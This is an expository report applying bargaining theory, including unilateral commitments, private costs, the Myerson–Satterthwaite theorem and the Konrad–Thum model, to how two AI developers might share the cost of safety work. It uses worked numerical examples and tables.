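# Unilateral commitments and bargaining over shared safety investment when costs are private

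## What are the parties bargaining over, and what could a commitment change?

A public good, such as clean air or a lower risk of a disaster that would strike everyone, benefits every party no matter who pays for it. Each party therefore has a reason to let others pay, and the parties may have to bargain over who contributes. Economists have studied such bargaining largely with climate treaties in mind. Part of their work is about whether a joint agreement becomes more or less likely if one party commits to paying its share before the talks begin.

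Companies that build advanced AI systems face a version of the same problem, because some of one company's safety work also helps its rivals. Felstead's (2025) legal study, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation between AI laboratories that include joint testing of models, disclosure of safety incidents and near-misses, exchange of safety methods, and shared computing power for safety research. If one laboratory pays to develop a way to detect a dangerous behaviour and shares it, the others become safer without paying for the research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the resulting incentive for each actor to let others bear the cost of safety investments that benefit them all.

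Competition raises the cost of investing in safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and companies have too little reason to invest in reducing harms that fall mostly on third parties. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two AI firms that face a common disaster. They identify one obstacle to restraint as each firm's expectation that its rival may press ahead if it slows down. In their model, the firms choose only how fast to develop, safety improves at a fixed rate that neither firm pays for, and the firms do not negotiate. Studying who pays for safety, and on what terms, requires a different and much simpler model.

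### Two developers, two contributions

Suppose that two developers, A and B, can each fund a piece of safety work, either in full or not at all. Each contribution is worth 10 to A and 10 to B, and costs its maker 10 + c, where c is between 0 and 10 and may differ between the two developers. The units could be millions of dollars. The payoffs follow a laboratory experiment in *To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014), where c was a whole number from 1 to 9.

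Let c be 4 for A and 6 for B, so A's contribution costs 14 and B's costs 16. If both contribute, each receives benefits of 20, which leaves A with 6 and B with 4 after costs. Payoffs in the other cases are calculated the same way.

| | B contributes | B does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | A gets 6, B gets 4 | A gets −4, B gets 10 |
| **A does not contribute** | A gets 10, B gets −6 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

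Whatever B does, A is 4 better off not contributing. It gets 10 instead of 6 if B contributes, and 0 instead of −4 if B does not. B is likewise 6 better off not contributing, whatever A does. Left to themselves, neither contributes and both get 0, although both would prefer the top left cell. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and it does not depend on the particular numbers. A contribution returns 10 to the party that makes it and costs 10 + c, so it leaves that party c worse off whatever the other does, but if both contribute, each ends up with 10 − c. The dilemma therefore arises for any c strictly between 0 and 10. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes a race to the bottom on AI safety in similar terms, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

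The total surplus is the two developers' joint gain, which is the sum of their benefits minus the sum of their contribution costs. When both contribute, the benefits are 40 and the costs are 30, so the total surplus is 10. If only A contributes, the benefits are 20 and the cost is 14, so the total surplus is 6. Even a single contribution is therefore worthwhile for the pair, though never for the developer who makes it.

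The table assumes that everyone can see both costs. This report is about the case where each developer's contribution cost, c, is private, meaning that only that developer knows it. The other developer knows only that c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. Private costs seem a reasonable assumption for AI companies. What a developer gives up when it moves engineers to safety work or holds back a release depends on how good its unreleased models are and how soon it could sell them. A rival would have to estimate this cost because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, such internal capabilities are often private.

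The example ignores commercial competition, which matters to real developers. It assumes that B's contribution helps A by 10, does A no harm, and gives B no commercial advantage over A. These assumptions are reasonable for some safety work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points to safety advances that offer little competitive edge and serve a common interest, and compares them with the safety information and standards on which Boeing and Airbus collaborate. The assumptions are less reasonable for a delayed release, because one developer may gain sales when the other holds back.

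### The offer and the fallback

The talks take the simplest form that still leaves something to bargain over. A proposes that both developers contribute and that one make a side payment to the other, in money or an equivalent, which for AI developers might be computing time or the loan of a research team. The side payment, t, is positive when A pays B and negative when B pays A. Because one party receives what the other pays, t cancels out of the total surplus and determines only how much each party gets.

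A's proposal is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which B can accept or reject but cannot counter. If B accepts, the side payment changes hands and both developers must contribute. If B rejects, the talks end, no money moves, and each developer decides alone whether to contribute. A party's fallback is what it gets if the talks fail. In the prisoners' dilemma above, where neither party contributes unless it must, the fallback is 0 for both. The fallback matters in what follows because no party will knowingly accept a deal that leaves it with less.

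This analysis assumes that the parties keep any agreement they accept. That is a large assumption for climate treaties because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, no common institution exists to enforce contracts between states. Most research on these treaties has therefore dealt with enforcement. Companies can at least sign contracts under a shared legal system, and Felstead argues that direct relationships between laboratories can support binding commitments. Setting enforcement aside isolates the effect of not knowing the other side's costs.

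### What A gives up by going first

A unilateral commitment is a binding, unconditional promise by one party to contribute, made before bargaining and known to the other party. Because the promise is unconditional, A will pay its 14 whether or not B pays anything. A promise to contribute only if B does too is a conditional commitment. Some of the economics papers call the unconditional kind a pre-commitment.

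People who favour such promises usually expect them to set an example. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the European Union seems to regard early environmental commitments as a way of motivating others to follow. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) studied a related question about organisations, asking how a leader can induce rational people to follow her voluntarily even though she has incentives to mislead them. With two developers, A's promise might persuade B that A is serious or that the safety work is worth having, or it might make B feel that it ought to reciprocate.

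The opposing intuition comes from trade. A's contribution is worth 10 to B, so B would be willing to pay for it. Once A has promised it unconditionally, B will receive it anyway and has no reason to pay. In Hoffmann and colleagues' terms, A can then no longer sell its willingness to cooperate and has to offer B something to join.

This may look odd to readers who know commitment as a source of bargaining power. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), the classic account, defined the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" and held that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In its example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him.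 The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling concluded that when each side knows the other's limit, whoever makes the first firm offer wins.

A's promise to contribute is as voluntary and irreversible as the commitment Schelling's buyer makes, but A gives up the ability to refuse, whereas the buyer gives up the ability to concede. B had to pay for A's contribution because A could refuse to make it. The structure of the talks also gives A one commitment of Schelling's kind, since a take-it-or-leave-it offer is a demand from which A cannot retreat. A unilateral promise to contribute works against that commitment.

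Theorists have not agreed on whether unilateral commitments help. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, find that a unilateral commitment lowers the probability of an efficient agreement. Brandt and Nannerup (2013) show that, depending on its private information, a country may have an incentive to overinvest in national climate policy before an agreement. Helm and Wirl (2016), using a different model of climate negotiations with private information, find that a commitment to cut emissions before the talks always reduces total emissions. These findings need not contradict one another, because total emissions and the chance of agreement are different outcomes.

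### The same deal when both costs are known

Before introducing private costs, we work out what the commitment does when both developers know both costs. As before, c is 4 for A and 6 for B.

Without a commitment, B's fallback is 0. The joint deal gives B 4 before any side payment, so B will accept as long as A asks for no more than 4. A therefore asks for exactly 4 (t = −4). This leaves B indifferent, and the usual convention is that an indifferent party accepts. A could also ask for slightly less, so that B strictly prefers to accept. When A asks for 4, A takes the whole surplus, ending with 6 + 4 = 10, and B ends with 4 − 4 = 0.

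If A commits first and the talks fail, A still pays its 14 but receives only the 10 that its own contribution is worth to it, so its fallback drops to −4. B's fallback rises to 10 because B benefits from A's work without contributing. The joint deal gives B only 4 before any side payment, so A must pay B 6 to bring it in. A ends with 6 − 6 = 0, and B with 4 + 6 = 10.

| | No commitment | A commits first |
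|---|---|---|
| Fallback | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 10 |
| Side payment | B pays A 4 | A pays B 6 |
| A's final payoff | 10 | 0 |
| B's final payoff | 0 | 10 |
| Total surplus | 10 | 10 |

Once A has made the promise, paying the 6 is sensible, even though A gains nothing from the arrangement as a whole. A spends the 14 either way, and paying the 6 secures B's contribution, which is worth 10 to A. A therefore ends up with 0 instead of the −4 it would get by refusing.

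Both versions of the talks end in agreement, with the same two contributions and the same total surplus. The commitment only shifts 10 of that surplus, the value to B of A's contribution, from A to B. The same holds for other costs. If cA and cB are A's and B's values of c, A ends with 20 − cA − cB without the commitment and 10 − cA − cB with it, while B goes from 0 to 10. If the costs were higher, say 7 for A and 8 for B, A would end with 5 without the commitment and −5 with it. Once committed, A would still choose to pay B, since its fallback would be −7.

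Agreement also doesn't depend on A making the offer. With the original costs of 4 and 6 and no commitment, any side payment from A to B between −4 and 6 leaves both developers at least as well off as their fallbacks. As the proposer, A chooses −4. If B made the offer, it would demand 6 from A and keep the whole surplus of 10. After A's commitment, the acceptable side payments run from 6 to 10. This range is only 4 units wide, down from 10, but a proposer who knows its endpoints will always choose a payment within it.

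When costs are private, A no longer knows B's c. In the talks without a commitment, A could ask for 4 only because it knew that c was 6. Had c been 8, the same demand would have left B with −2 and B would have refused, although a demand of 2 would have suited them both. A committed developer can make the same mistake, because B would reject its payment of 6 if c were 8 and B therefore needed 8. Mihm (2017), in *Essays on the Effects of Asymmetric Information and Behavioral Biases*, describes this as the source of the inefficiency, since A may offer too little when it does not know B's cost, and B then rejects the offer. The chance of agreement is the probability, over all possible costs, that B accepts the offer, and A's promise can now change that probability as well as the division of the gains.

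## Why can a deal that benefits both sides fail when costs are private?

A seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay may ask too much and lose a sale that would have benefited both. Economists have studied this problem in ordinary sales, and their results also apply to A and B because the two developers' bargain has the same structure.

### The joint deal as a sale

As before, contributing makes B worse off by cB. In exchange, B gets the benefit of A's contribution, worth 10, and the side payment t. B is therefore like a seller who gives up something worth cB to it for a price of 10 + t.

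A is the buyer. The joint deal leaves A with 10 − cA − t, which equals 20 − cA minus the price of 10 + t, so the buyer's value is 20 − cA.

When cA is 4 and cB is 6, B is a seller with a cost of 6 and A is a buyer with a value of 16. Any price from 6 to 16 suits both, and the total surplus is the gap between value and cost, 20 − cA − cB, or 10 here. A's own contribution counts as the first 10 of the price, and a side payment adjusts the price up or down from there. This price range therefore corresponds to the side payments between −4 and 6 in the case where both costs are known.

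### Why both sides exaggerate

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that private information makes some failures unavoidable in many sales. Their theorem applies when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are statistically independent and each can lie anywhere in a known range. If the ranges overlap, a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No procedure can then produce a sale exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, unless an outsider adds money or some party has to take part at an expected loss.

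The theorem applies to the running example only if costs have a wider range. Suppose for now that c can take any value from 0 to 20, so that B's cost as a seller and A's value as a buyer are both spread evenly over that range. Suppose also that the developers can agree only to both contribute or both stay out. (Without this restriction, the pair would be better off if a developer whose c exceeds 10 stayed out while the other contributed alone.) The joint deal is then worthwhile when cA + cB is below 20, which happens half the time.

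A mediator might try to reach all these deals by asking each developer for its cost. If the two reports add up to less than 20, both contribute, and a side payment splits the reported surplus equally. With honest reports of 4 and 6, each developer gains 5. But if B reports 10 instead of 6, the surplus appears to be 6, so the mediator has A pay B 3 to give each an apparent gain of 3. B's true gain is 10 − 6 + 3 = 7.

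Exaggeration is risky because it can prevent a worthwhile deal. If A's c had been 12, the reports would have added up to 22 and the mediator would have called the deal off. B would have missed a gain of 1, its half of the true surplus of 2. But a modest exaggeration prevents only deals with little surplus to share, and it improves B's terms in all the others. Both B and A are therefore tempted to exaggerate.

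To prevent this failure, a payment rule would have to meet two conditions. *Neutral public good mechanisms* (Kim, 2022) sets them out for two people deciding whether to produce a public good. The rule must be incentive compatible, meaning that neither party expects to gain by misreporting while the other is honest. It must also be individually rational, meaning that neither party expects to end up below its fallback, whatever its private information.

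Under any rule that meets both conditions and reaches every worthwhile deal, a developer could overstate its cost by one unit and keep the extra unit whenever the deal went ahead. To make honest reporting worthwhile, the rule must leave that developer better off than one whose cost really is one unit higher, by about one unit times the chance of a deal. These gains add up from the highest possible cost downwards. With costs from 0 to 20, they give each developer an average gain of at least 3.33. The average total surplus, counting the cases with no deal as zero, is also 3.33, so the two developers together would need at least twice the surplus available.

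Someone outside the deal would have to supply the missing 3.33. Myerson and Satterthwaite's more general result gives the same amount, since it puts the smallest sufficient subsidy at one sixth of the range of costs.

Their theorem covers every way of bargaining, including long exchanges of bids, because of the revelation principle. Suppose a mediator asks both sides for their costs in confidence, works out what each would have done in the original bargaining, and imposes the resulting outcome. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by behaving differently in the original bargaining. So it is enough to examine schemes in which both sides report their costs honestly.

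The theorem requires that costs can fall anywhere in their ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A sale is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3. At a fixed price of 2, the sale happens in exactly that case, and neither side has any reason to lie. If the values in between have even a small chance of occurring, the impossibility returns.

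### How much of the surplus can the parties save?

Since no scheme can reach every worthwhile deal, Myerson and Satterthwaite looked for the one that produces the largest average surplus. Under that scheme, when costs are evenly spread, the deal goes ahead only if the surplus is at least a quarter of the range. For costs from 0 to 20, the surplus must be at least 5. The deal is worthwhile in 16 of 32 cases but goes ahead in only 9.

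A simple game achieves this result. Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied a sale in which both sides name a price simultaneously and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that its equilibrium does as well as any possible scheme when costs are evenly spread. In the two developers' case, a developer whose true cost is c claims a cost of 5 + ⅔c. If the true costs are 6 and 4, the developers claim 9 and about 7.7, which add up to less than 20, so the deal goes ahead. If the true costs are 7 and 9, they claim about 9.7 and 11, which add up to more than 20, so the deal fails even though it would have produced a surplus of 4.

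The table below compares this benchmark with other arrangements for costs from 0 to 20. The figures for the deal without a payment follow directly from the example, and the rest come from scaling up Myerson and Satterthwaite's results.

| Arrangement | When both contribute | Cases out of 32 | Average total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal | cA + cB at most 20 | 16 | 3.33 |
| Best scheme without outside money | cA + cB at most 15 | 9 | 2.81 |
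| Fixed deal with no side payment | cA and cB each at most 10 | 8 | 2.50 |
| Profit-maximising broker | cA + cB at most 10 | 4 | 1.67 |

The best scheme loses 7 of the 16 worthwhile deals but only about 16% of the possible surplus, because the lost deals are the least valuable. A broker who controls all trade does much worse, because the broker blocks some deals to protect their own margin.

The fixed deal performs surprisingly well. Both developers contribute if both are willing, and neither pays the other. Neither can get better terms by exaggerating its costs, because the terms do not depend on what either reports. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that the loss is at most half the possible gains when the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. Here the two medians are equal, at the edge of that condition, and the loss is a quarter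 of the possible gains.

### Why the running example escapes the theorem

In the running example, c is at most 10, so B's cost as a seller lies between 0 and 10 and A's value as a buyer lies between 10 and 20. The theorem does not apply because these ranges meet only at 10. A price of 10, which means no side payment, always works. If both developers contribute and no money changes hands, each ends up with 10 − c, which is never negative. Both can therefore accept this deal whatever their costs, and it always produces the full surplus.

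Private costs therefore do not make failure inevitable here. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) analyses bargains in which both sides know that agreement is better for the pair, but neither knows how well the other would do without it. The running example fits if we treat the joint deal as dividing a sum of 20. B receives the price, A keeps the rest, and each developer saves its own c if the talks fail.

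van Damme and Lang contrast their setting with Myerson and Satterthwaite's. Efficient schemes exist in theirs, but the expected outcome for each party cannot depend on its private information. The reason is simple when the two costs are independent. If a developer with a high c could expect better terms than one with a low c, the low-cost developer would claim to have a high cost. An efficient scheme has to offer the same expected terms to everyone, as the deal without a side payment does. A scheme that compensates high-cost developers has to let some deals fail or lose value in another way.

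A may still prefer to risk a failure. Suppose A's c is 4. Without a side payment, the deal is certain to succeed and A gets 6. If A instead demands 2 from B, it gets 8 whenever B accepts. B accepts if its own c is at most 8, which happens eight times in ten, so A's average payoff rises to 6.4. But B's average payoff falls from 5 to 3.2, so the average total surplus falls from 11 to 9.6.

When c can reach 20, even two developers who wanted to maximise their joint surplus could not design a scheme that always worked. When c is at most 10, such a scheme exists, and talks fail only because A, which makes the offer, tries to get more than the safe deal would give it. Fixing the side payment at zero would then prevent every failure, but A would lose its advantage as the proposer.

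If A commits unilaterally, this safe deal is no longer possible, because B would no longer gain from contributing without payment. A would have to pay B 10 to be sure of B's agreement, and B's contribution is worth 10 to A, so A would gain nothing from the deal.

### What happens with more parties?

Private information makes agreement harder to reach in large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's consent. They proved that if each person's valuation is private and independent of the others, the probability of reaching an efficient agreement goes to zero as the group grows. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, reached a similar result for a polluting plant that must compensate its neighbours.

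*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) attributes the failure to each person's strong bargaining position. People barely harmed by a polluting plant can pretend to be badly harmed, so the plant has to pay them enough to make honesty worthwhile. In a large population, these payments exceed what the project can afford.

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, describe how the incentive to be honest weakens as a group grows. People who gain from a change understate their gains, and people who lose exaggerate their losses, restrained only by the risk that a lie will defeat the proposal. This risk is substantial in a group of two, as it was for B in the mediator example. In a group of thousands, one person's report hardly affects the decision, so people have little reason to be honest.

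Lehrer and Neeman cite work by Libecap and Wiggins on American oil fields, where owners generally agreed that operating each field as a unit was efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the country, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unitized. The case fits the theory, but it does not by itself show how much of the delay came from private information rather than other obstacles to joint operation.

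Large numbers do not always cause a breakdown. If each of n developers can make a contribution worth 10 to every developer, and all of them contribute, each ends up with 10n − 10 − c. With three developers this is 20 − c, so everyone can accept the deal without a side payment, by a wider margin than with two. The outcome depends on whether a single set of terms suits every possible participant. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which it is common knowledge that the group as a whole would gain, yet the probability of agreement goes to zero as the group grows.

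The result also depends on valuations being independent. Pesendorfer shows that if people's costs are correlated, a mediator can judge whether each report is plausible by comparing it with the others. In his model, which rules out charging the participants, large groups can then reach the efficient decision.

### Delay as evidence

If the parties can make further offers, they may still agree after a rejection, but they may waste time first. *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad, 2007) models two districts or countries with private information that bargain over policies that affect each other. Side payments let the agreement reflect local conditions better, but they also create conflict and therefore delay. Harstad derives conditions under which prohibiting side payments is efficient.

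*Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) attributes the delay in Harstad's model to each party's wish to signal a low valuation of the public good. Waiting works as a signal only because it destroys value, and a party that values the agreement highly loses more by waiting. A party that holds out therefore gives its counterpart some reason to believe that it does not need the deal, which a mere statement would not do.

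Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), in *Bargaining Under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*, use the same principle to design a bargaining rule for trade and for public goods. The parties report their private values and share the surplus equally. Every worthwhile deal eventually goes ahead, and the larger the surplus, the sooner the parties reach agreement. Exaggerating a cost would bring better terms but a longer wait, and the rule sets the wait so that reporting costs truthfully is always best.

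With two parties, the share of the surplus left after the delay under this rule equals the actual surplus divided by the largest possible surplus, which is 20 in the running example. When cA is 4 and cB is 6, the surplus is 10, so the delay wastes half of it and each developer gets 2.5. Averaged over all costs from 0 to 10, the developers keep a total of 5.83, compared with 10 if they both contribute at once without a side payment. The difference comes from insisting on an equal split, which requires terms that respond to private costs.

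The rule also requires the parties to wait after they have learned enough to agree. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk point out that if the parties could skip this delay, they would lose their incentive to be honest. In their bargaining game, the parties wait because anyone who tries to skip the delay faces the threat of much worse terms.

### Choosing to be hard to read

So far, the parties' costs have been private because of circumstances. Lamprecht and Thum ask what happens when a party deliberately makes itself hard to assess. In their model, two parties with publicly known production costs can vary the amount of a public good. The high-cost party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to pay the low-cost party to provide the good. If both know everything, the party making the offer takes the agreement's whole surplus, as A does when costs are known.

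The low-cost party can protect itself by sending a delegate with unclear political views. For this delegate, each unit of the public good carries either an extra political cost or a political benefit of the same size, with equal probability. On average, the delegate is no tougher than the party. But the party making the offer must now choose between a safe offer that either kind of delegate would accept and a lower, riskier one that only the more willing kind would accept.

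If the uncertainty is small, the other side does better with the safe offer. This offer compensates the low-cost party as though its delegate were of the reluctant kind, which leaves that party with a profit on every unit. More uncertainty raises the profit per unit, but beyond a certain point the other side would switch to the risky offer, and the low-cost party would lose its advantage. The low-cost party therefore keeps the uncertainty below that point, so the offer remains safe and the parties always reach an agreement.

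The parties still provide too little of the public good, because the one making the offer has to pay an inflated rate for each unit and so asks for fewer units than would be best for the pair. Lamprecht and Thum find that agreement remains certain when both parties send delegates of this kind, and that total welfare is at least as high as when only one does. They contrast this with earlier work by Konrad and Thum on dividing a fixed sum, where bargaining may fail in some equilibria with two such delegates. In the running example, each contribution is all or nothing, so the developers cannot respond to a high price by agreeing on a smaller amount of safety work.

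## Why does contributing first lower the chance of agreement in the Konrad–Thum model?

Konrad and Thum compare talks in which A can still withhold its contribution with talks in which A has already committed to it. In both versions, costs are private and A makes B a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A knowingly risks refusal in both to get better terms, but it takes a larger risk after committing. In the running example, B accepts 75% of the time without the commitment and 50% of the time with it.

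Konrad and Thum wrote about countries negotiating over emission cuts. According to Lamprecht and Thum, the private part of the cost is political. Outsiders can estimate what it costs to cut emissions, but they cannot easily tell how much signing an agreement would hurt a politician with voters or party colleagues. Konrad and Thum let costs and side payments take any value in a range. Hoffmann and colleagues multiplied the values by ten and used whole numbers so that people could play the game in a laboratory. The running example uses the larger scale but still allows any value in the range.

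### The stages of the talks

Each developer first learns its own c. A then makes its take-it-or-leave-it offer, B accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection each decides separately whether to contribute. In the version with a commitment, A must contribute whatever happens, and B knows this from the start. After a rejection, only B still has a decision to make.

Solving such a game starts from the end. After a rejection, a developer that is free to choose does not contribute. B can therefore work out exactly what it would get by rejecting an offer, and it accepts any offer that leaves it at least as well off.

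B's answer does not depend on its beliefs about A's cost, cA, because cA affects only A's payoff once the terms are set, and B can predict what A will do after a rejection without knowing cA. A therefore cannot gain by using its offer to signal a high or low cost. A faces only a pricing problem, weighing better terms against a higher risk of refusal.

### A's offer without a commitment

B is again like a seller with a cost of cB who receives a price of x = 10 + t. B accepts if cB is at most x, so the chance of agreement is F(x), the probability that cB is at most x.

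Let V stand for A's value as a buyer, 20 − cA. A's fallback is 0, so it chooses x to maximise

(V − x)F(x),

its gain from an agreement multiplied by the chance of getting one.

When cB is evenly spread from 0 to 10, F(x) is x/10. The product (V − x)x is largest when the two factors are equal, so A chooses x = V/2 = 10 − cA/2. Since x is 10 + t, the side payment is t = −cA/2, which means A asks B to pay half of cA.

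When cA is 4, V is 16 and A's best demand is 2, which B accepts 80% of the time. In general, the chance of agreement is 1 − cA/20, so it falls from 100% when cA is 0 to 50% when cA is 10, and averages 75%.

### A's offer after a commitment

Once A has committed, only the side payment t can compensate B for contributing, so B accepts if t is at least cB. The price x is now t.

A's calculation changes too. A pays for its own contribution whether or not B agrees, so cA no longer affects its offer. All A gains from an agreement is B's contribution, which is worth 10 to A, so A maximises (10 − x)F(x). This is the same problem as before with V = 10, and the solution is x = 5. A offers to pay B 5, and B accepts half the time.

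When developers A and B have costs of 4 and 6, the commitment prevents agreement. Without it, A asks for 2 and B accepts, which leaves A with 8 and B with 2. With it, A offers 5, but B needs 6 and refuses, so A ends up with −4 and B with 10. When each knew the other's cost, the same two developers reached agreement with or without the commitment.

A and B reach agreement in both versions for half of all possible cost pairs, only without the commitment for a quarter, and in neither version for the remaining quarter. The commitment never turns a refusal into an agreement, because without it B accepts at every cost up to at least 5, and with it B never accepts at a cost above 5.

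Hoffmann and colleagues give limits on the side payment for the wider class of cost distributions that the model covers. Without a commitment, the payment is above −10 and at most 0. Only a B with no extra cost would accept −10, while every possible B accepts 0, so A has no reason to pay anything. With a commitment, the payment is between 0, which B would refuse, and 10, at which A would gain nothing.

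### Why the offer becomes less generous

After committing, A offers B better payment terms, but the improvement is too small to keep B as willing to agree. With cA at 4, A goes from asking B for 2 to paying B 5, an improvement of 7. But B now gets A's contribution even without a deal, so it would need an improvement of 10 to be as willing as before. What A effectively pays for B's participation therefore falls from 8 to 5, and A would have to pay 8 to keep the chance of agreement at 80%.

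A does not pay that much because it now has less to lose if B refuses. The table shows A's average gain over its fallback at different prices, again with cA = 4.

| Highest B-cost satisfied (x) | Chance of agreement | A's average gain, no commitment | A's average gain after committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 5.5 | **2.5** |
| 6 | 60% | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 70% | 6.3 | 2.1 |
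| 8 | 80% | **6.4** | 1.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 100% | 6.0 | 0 |

Raising x from 5 to 6 leads B to accept in one more case out of ten. That extra agreement is worth 10 to an uncommitted A but only 4 to a committed one. A also pays 1 more in each of the five cases where B would have accepted anyway, a total of 5. The increase is therefore worthwhile only if A is uncommitted.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the same mechanism by explaining that if A has not committed, it gains more from an agreement and so bargains less aggressively to avoid losing it. *Unilateral Action and Negotiations about Climate Policy* (Konrad and Thum, 2011), an earlier version of Konrad and Thum's paper, also attributes the lower probability of agreement to smaller gains from cooperation.

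Committing leaves A with less to lose from a refusal, even though it makes A's own fallback worse. If A commits when cA is 4, its fallback falls from 0 to −4, which alone would make A more eager to agree and raise V by 4. But B's fallback rises by 10, so A has to pay B 10 more for any given chance of agreement, which lowers V by 10. Together, these changes reduce V from 16 to 10.

In general, V equals 20 − cA minus the sum of the two fallbacks. The commitment raises that sum from 0 to 10 − cA, the net value to the pair of A contributing alone. In this model, the commitment therefore lowers the chance of agreement most when A can do safety work at low cost, even though a low-cost developer might seem the natural one to go first. If cA is 0, the chance drops from 100% to 50%. If cA is 10, A's contribution costs exactly what it is worth to the pair, and the chance stays at 50%.

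The same reasoning applies to other changes that make failure less harmful. In 2018 Konrad and Thum used it to study cross-border abatement, in which one country pays for cheap emission cuts in another. They found, as Lamprecht and Thum report, that treaty negotiations are more likely to fail if countries can make such arrangements without a treaty.

A similar case can arise between the two developers. Suppose they can still carry out a smaller project if the talks fail, and that this project benefits A by 4 and leaves B unaffected. With cA at 4, V falls from 16 to 12. A then covers B's costs only up to 6, and the chance of agreement drops from 80% to 60%. The drop would be the same if the project benefited B instead, because B would then want 4 more to give it up. The smaller project may still be worth having, since a lower chance of agreement does not by itself mean the developers do worse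 overall.

### Does the result depend on evenly spread costs?

Whatever the distribution of B's costs, a larger V never makes A choose an offer that B is less likely to accept. Suppose A can make a generous offer that B accepts 80% of the time or a stingy one that B accepts 50% of the time. If V rises by 1, A's average gain rises by 0.8 under the generous offer and by 0.5 under the stingy one. A might therefore switch from the stingy offer to the generous one, but not the other way. Since a commitment lowers V for every cA below 10, it cannot raise the chance of agreement.

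Contributing first may leave the chance of agreement unchanged, though. Suppose B's c is either 2 or 8, with equal odds. A committed A can pay 2 and gain 8 half the time, or pay 8 and gain 2 for certain. The first option is better, with an average gain of 4, so the chance of agreement is 50%. An uncommitted A with a c of 4 does better by satisfying both kinds of B, because it gains 8 for certain instead of an average of 7 from satisfying only the low-cost kind. The chance of agreement is then 100%. But if A's c is 7, it does better by satisfying only the low-cost kind, for an average gain of 5.5 instead of a certain 5. In that case, the chance is 50% with or without the commitment.

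Konrad and Thum restrict the distribution of B's costs to get a strict result. The condition that matters in a problem like this one is that F(x)/f(x) must not fall as x rises, where f(x) is the density of B's costs at x. Hoffmann and colleagues probably mean this when they word the condition as a "non-negative inverse hazard rate". Read literally, their wording would exclude no distribution, because probabilities and densities are never negative.

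This ratio measures the cost of winning over one more B. When A raises its price slightly, it pays more to every B that would have accepted anyway, a group of size F(x), and gains new acceptances at a rate of f(x). At A's best price, these two effects balance:

V − x = F(x)/f(x).

The left side is what A gains from one more acceptance, and it falls as x rises. If the right side never falls, the two sides can be equal at only one price. A higher V raises that price, and the chance of agreement rises with it until B is certain to accept. With evenly spread costs, the ratio is x, which gives x = V/2 as before.

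The size of the effect depends on how costs are distributed. In the next table, A's c is uniformly distributed in every row, and only B's distribution changes. In the first row, the density of B's costs falls linearly from its peak at a cost of 0 to zero at a cost of 10. In the last row, it rises linearly from zero at a cost of 0. Both distributions satisfy the condition on F(x)/f(x).

| B's costs between 0 and 10 | Average chance, no commitment | Average chance after A commits |
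|---|---|---|
| Low costs more likely | 80% | 67% |
| Evenly spread | 75% | 50% |
| High costs more likely | 85% | 44% |

The gap is widest when B is likely to have a high cost. An uncommitted A with a c of 5 or less then asks for no side payment, because any demand would drive away too many potential partners. A committed A would have to pay close to 10 to bring in most of these partners, but B's contribution is worth only 10 to it. It therefore offers about 6.7, which B refuses more often than not.

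But if A has a fairly good idea of B's cost, the commitment may not change the chance of agreement. Suppose A knows that cB lies between 4 and 7, with all values equally likely. A committed A then does best to pay 7, which every possible B accepts. An uncommitted A also offers enough for every possible B to accept. The 25-point gap in the running example therefore depends on both the commitment and A knowing very little about B's cost.

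### What the model takes for granted

In the model, the developer that commits also makes the offer. The result depends on this, because committing lowers the chance of agreement by reducing the stake of the developer making the offer. If B made the offer instead, A's private cost would no longer affect A's answer once A had committed, and the comparison would have a different result.

A also doesn't choose whether to commit. It is bound in one version of the game and not in the other, and nothing in the model explains why it would bind itself. Hoffmann and colleagues expect that no A would do so voluntarily in this setting, and the running example supports this. With a c of 4, A gets 6.4 on average without the commitment and −1.5 with it. The loss is between 7.5 and 10 for every possible cA. A could not make up the loss by using the commitment to show that its cost is low, because B does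 not care what A's cost is.

In practice, parties that commit early presumably have reasons that the model leaves out. Hoffmann and colleagues note that supporters of early climate commitments usually argue that they give a country a competitive advantage in developing cleaner technologies. A commitment made for that reason could still weaken the country's position in the talks, but the model does not count the technological advantage against that loss.

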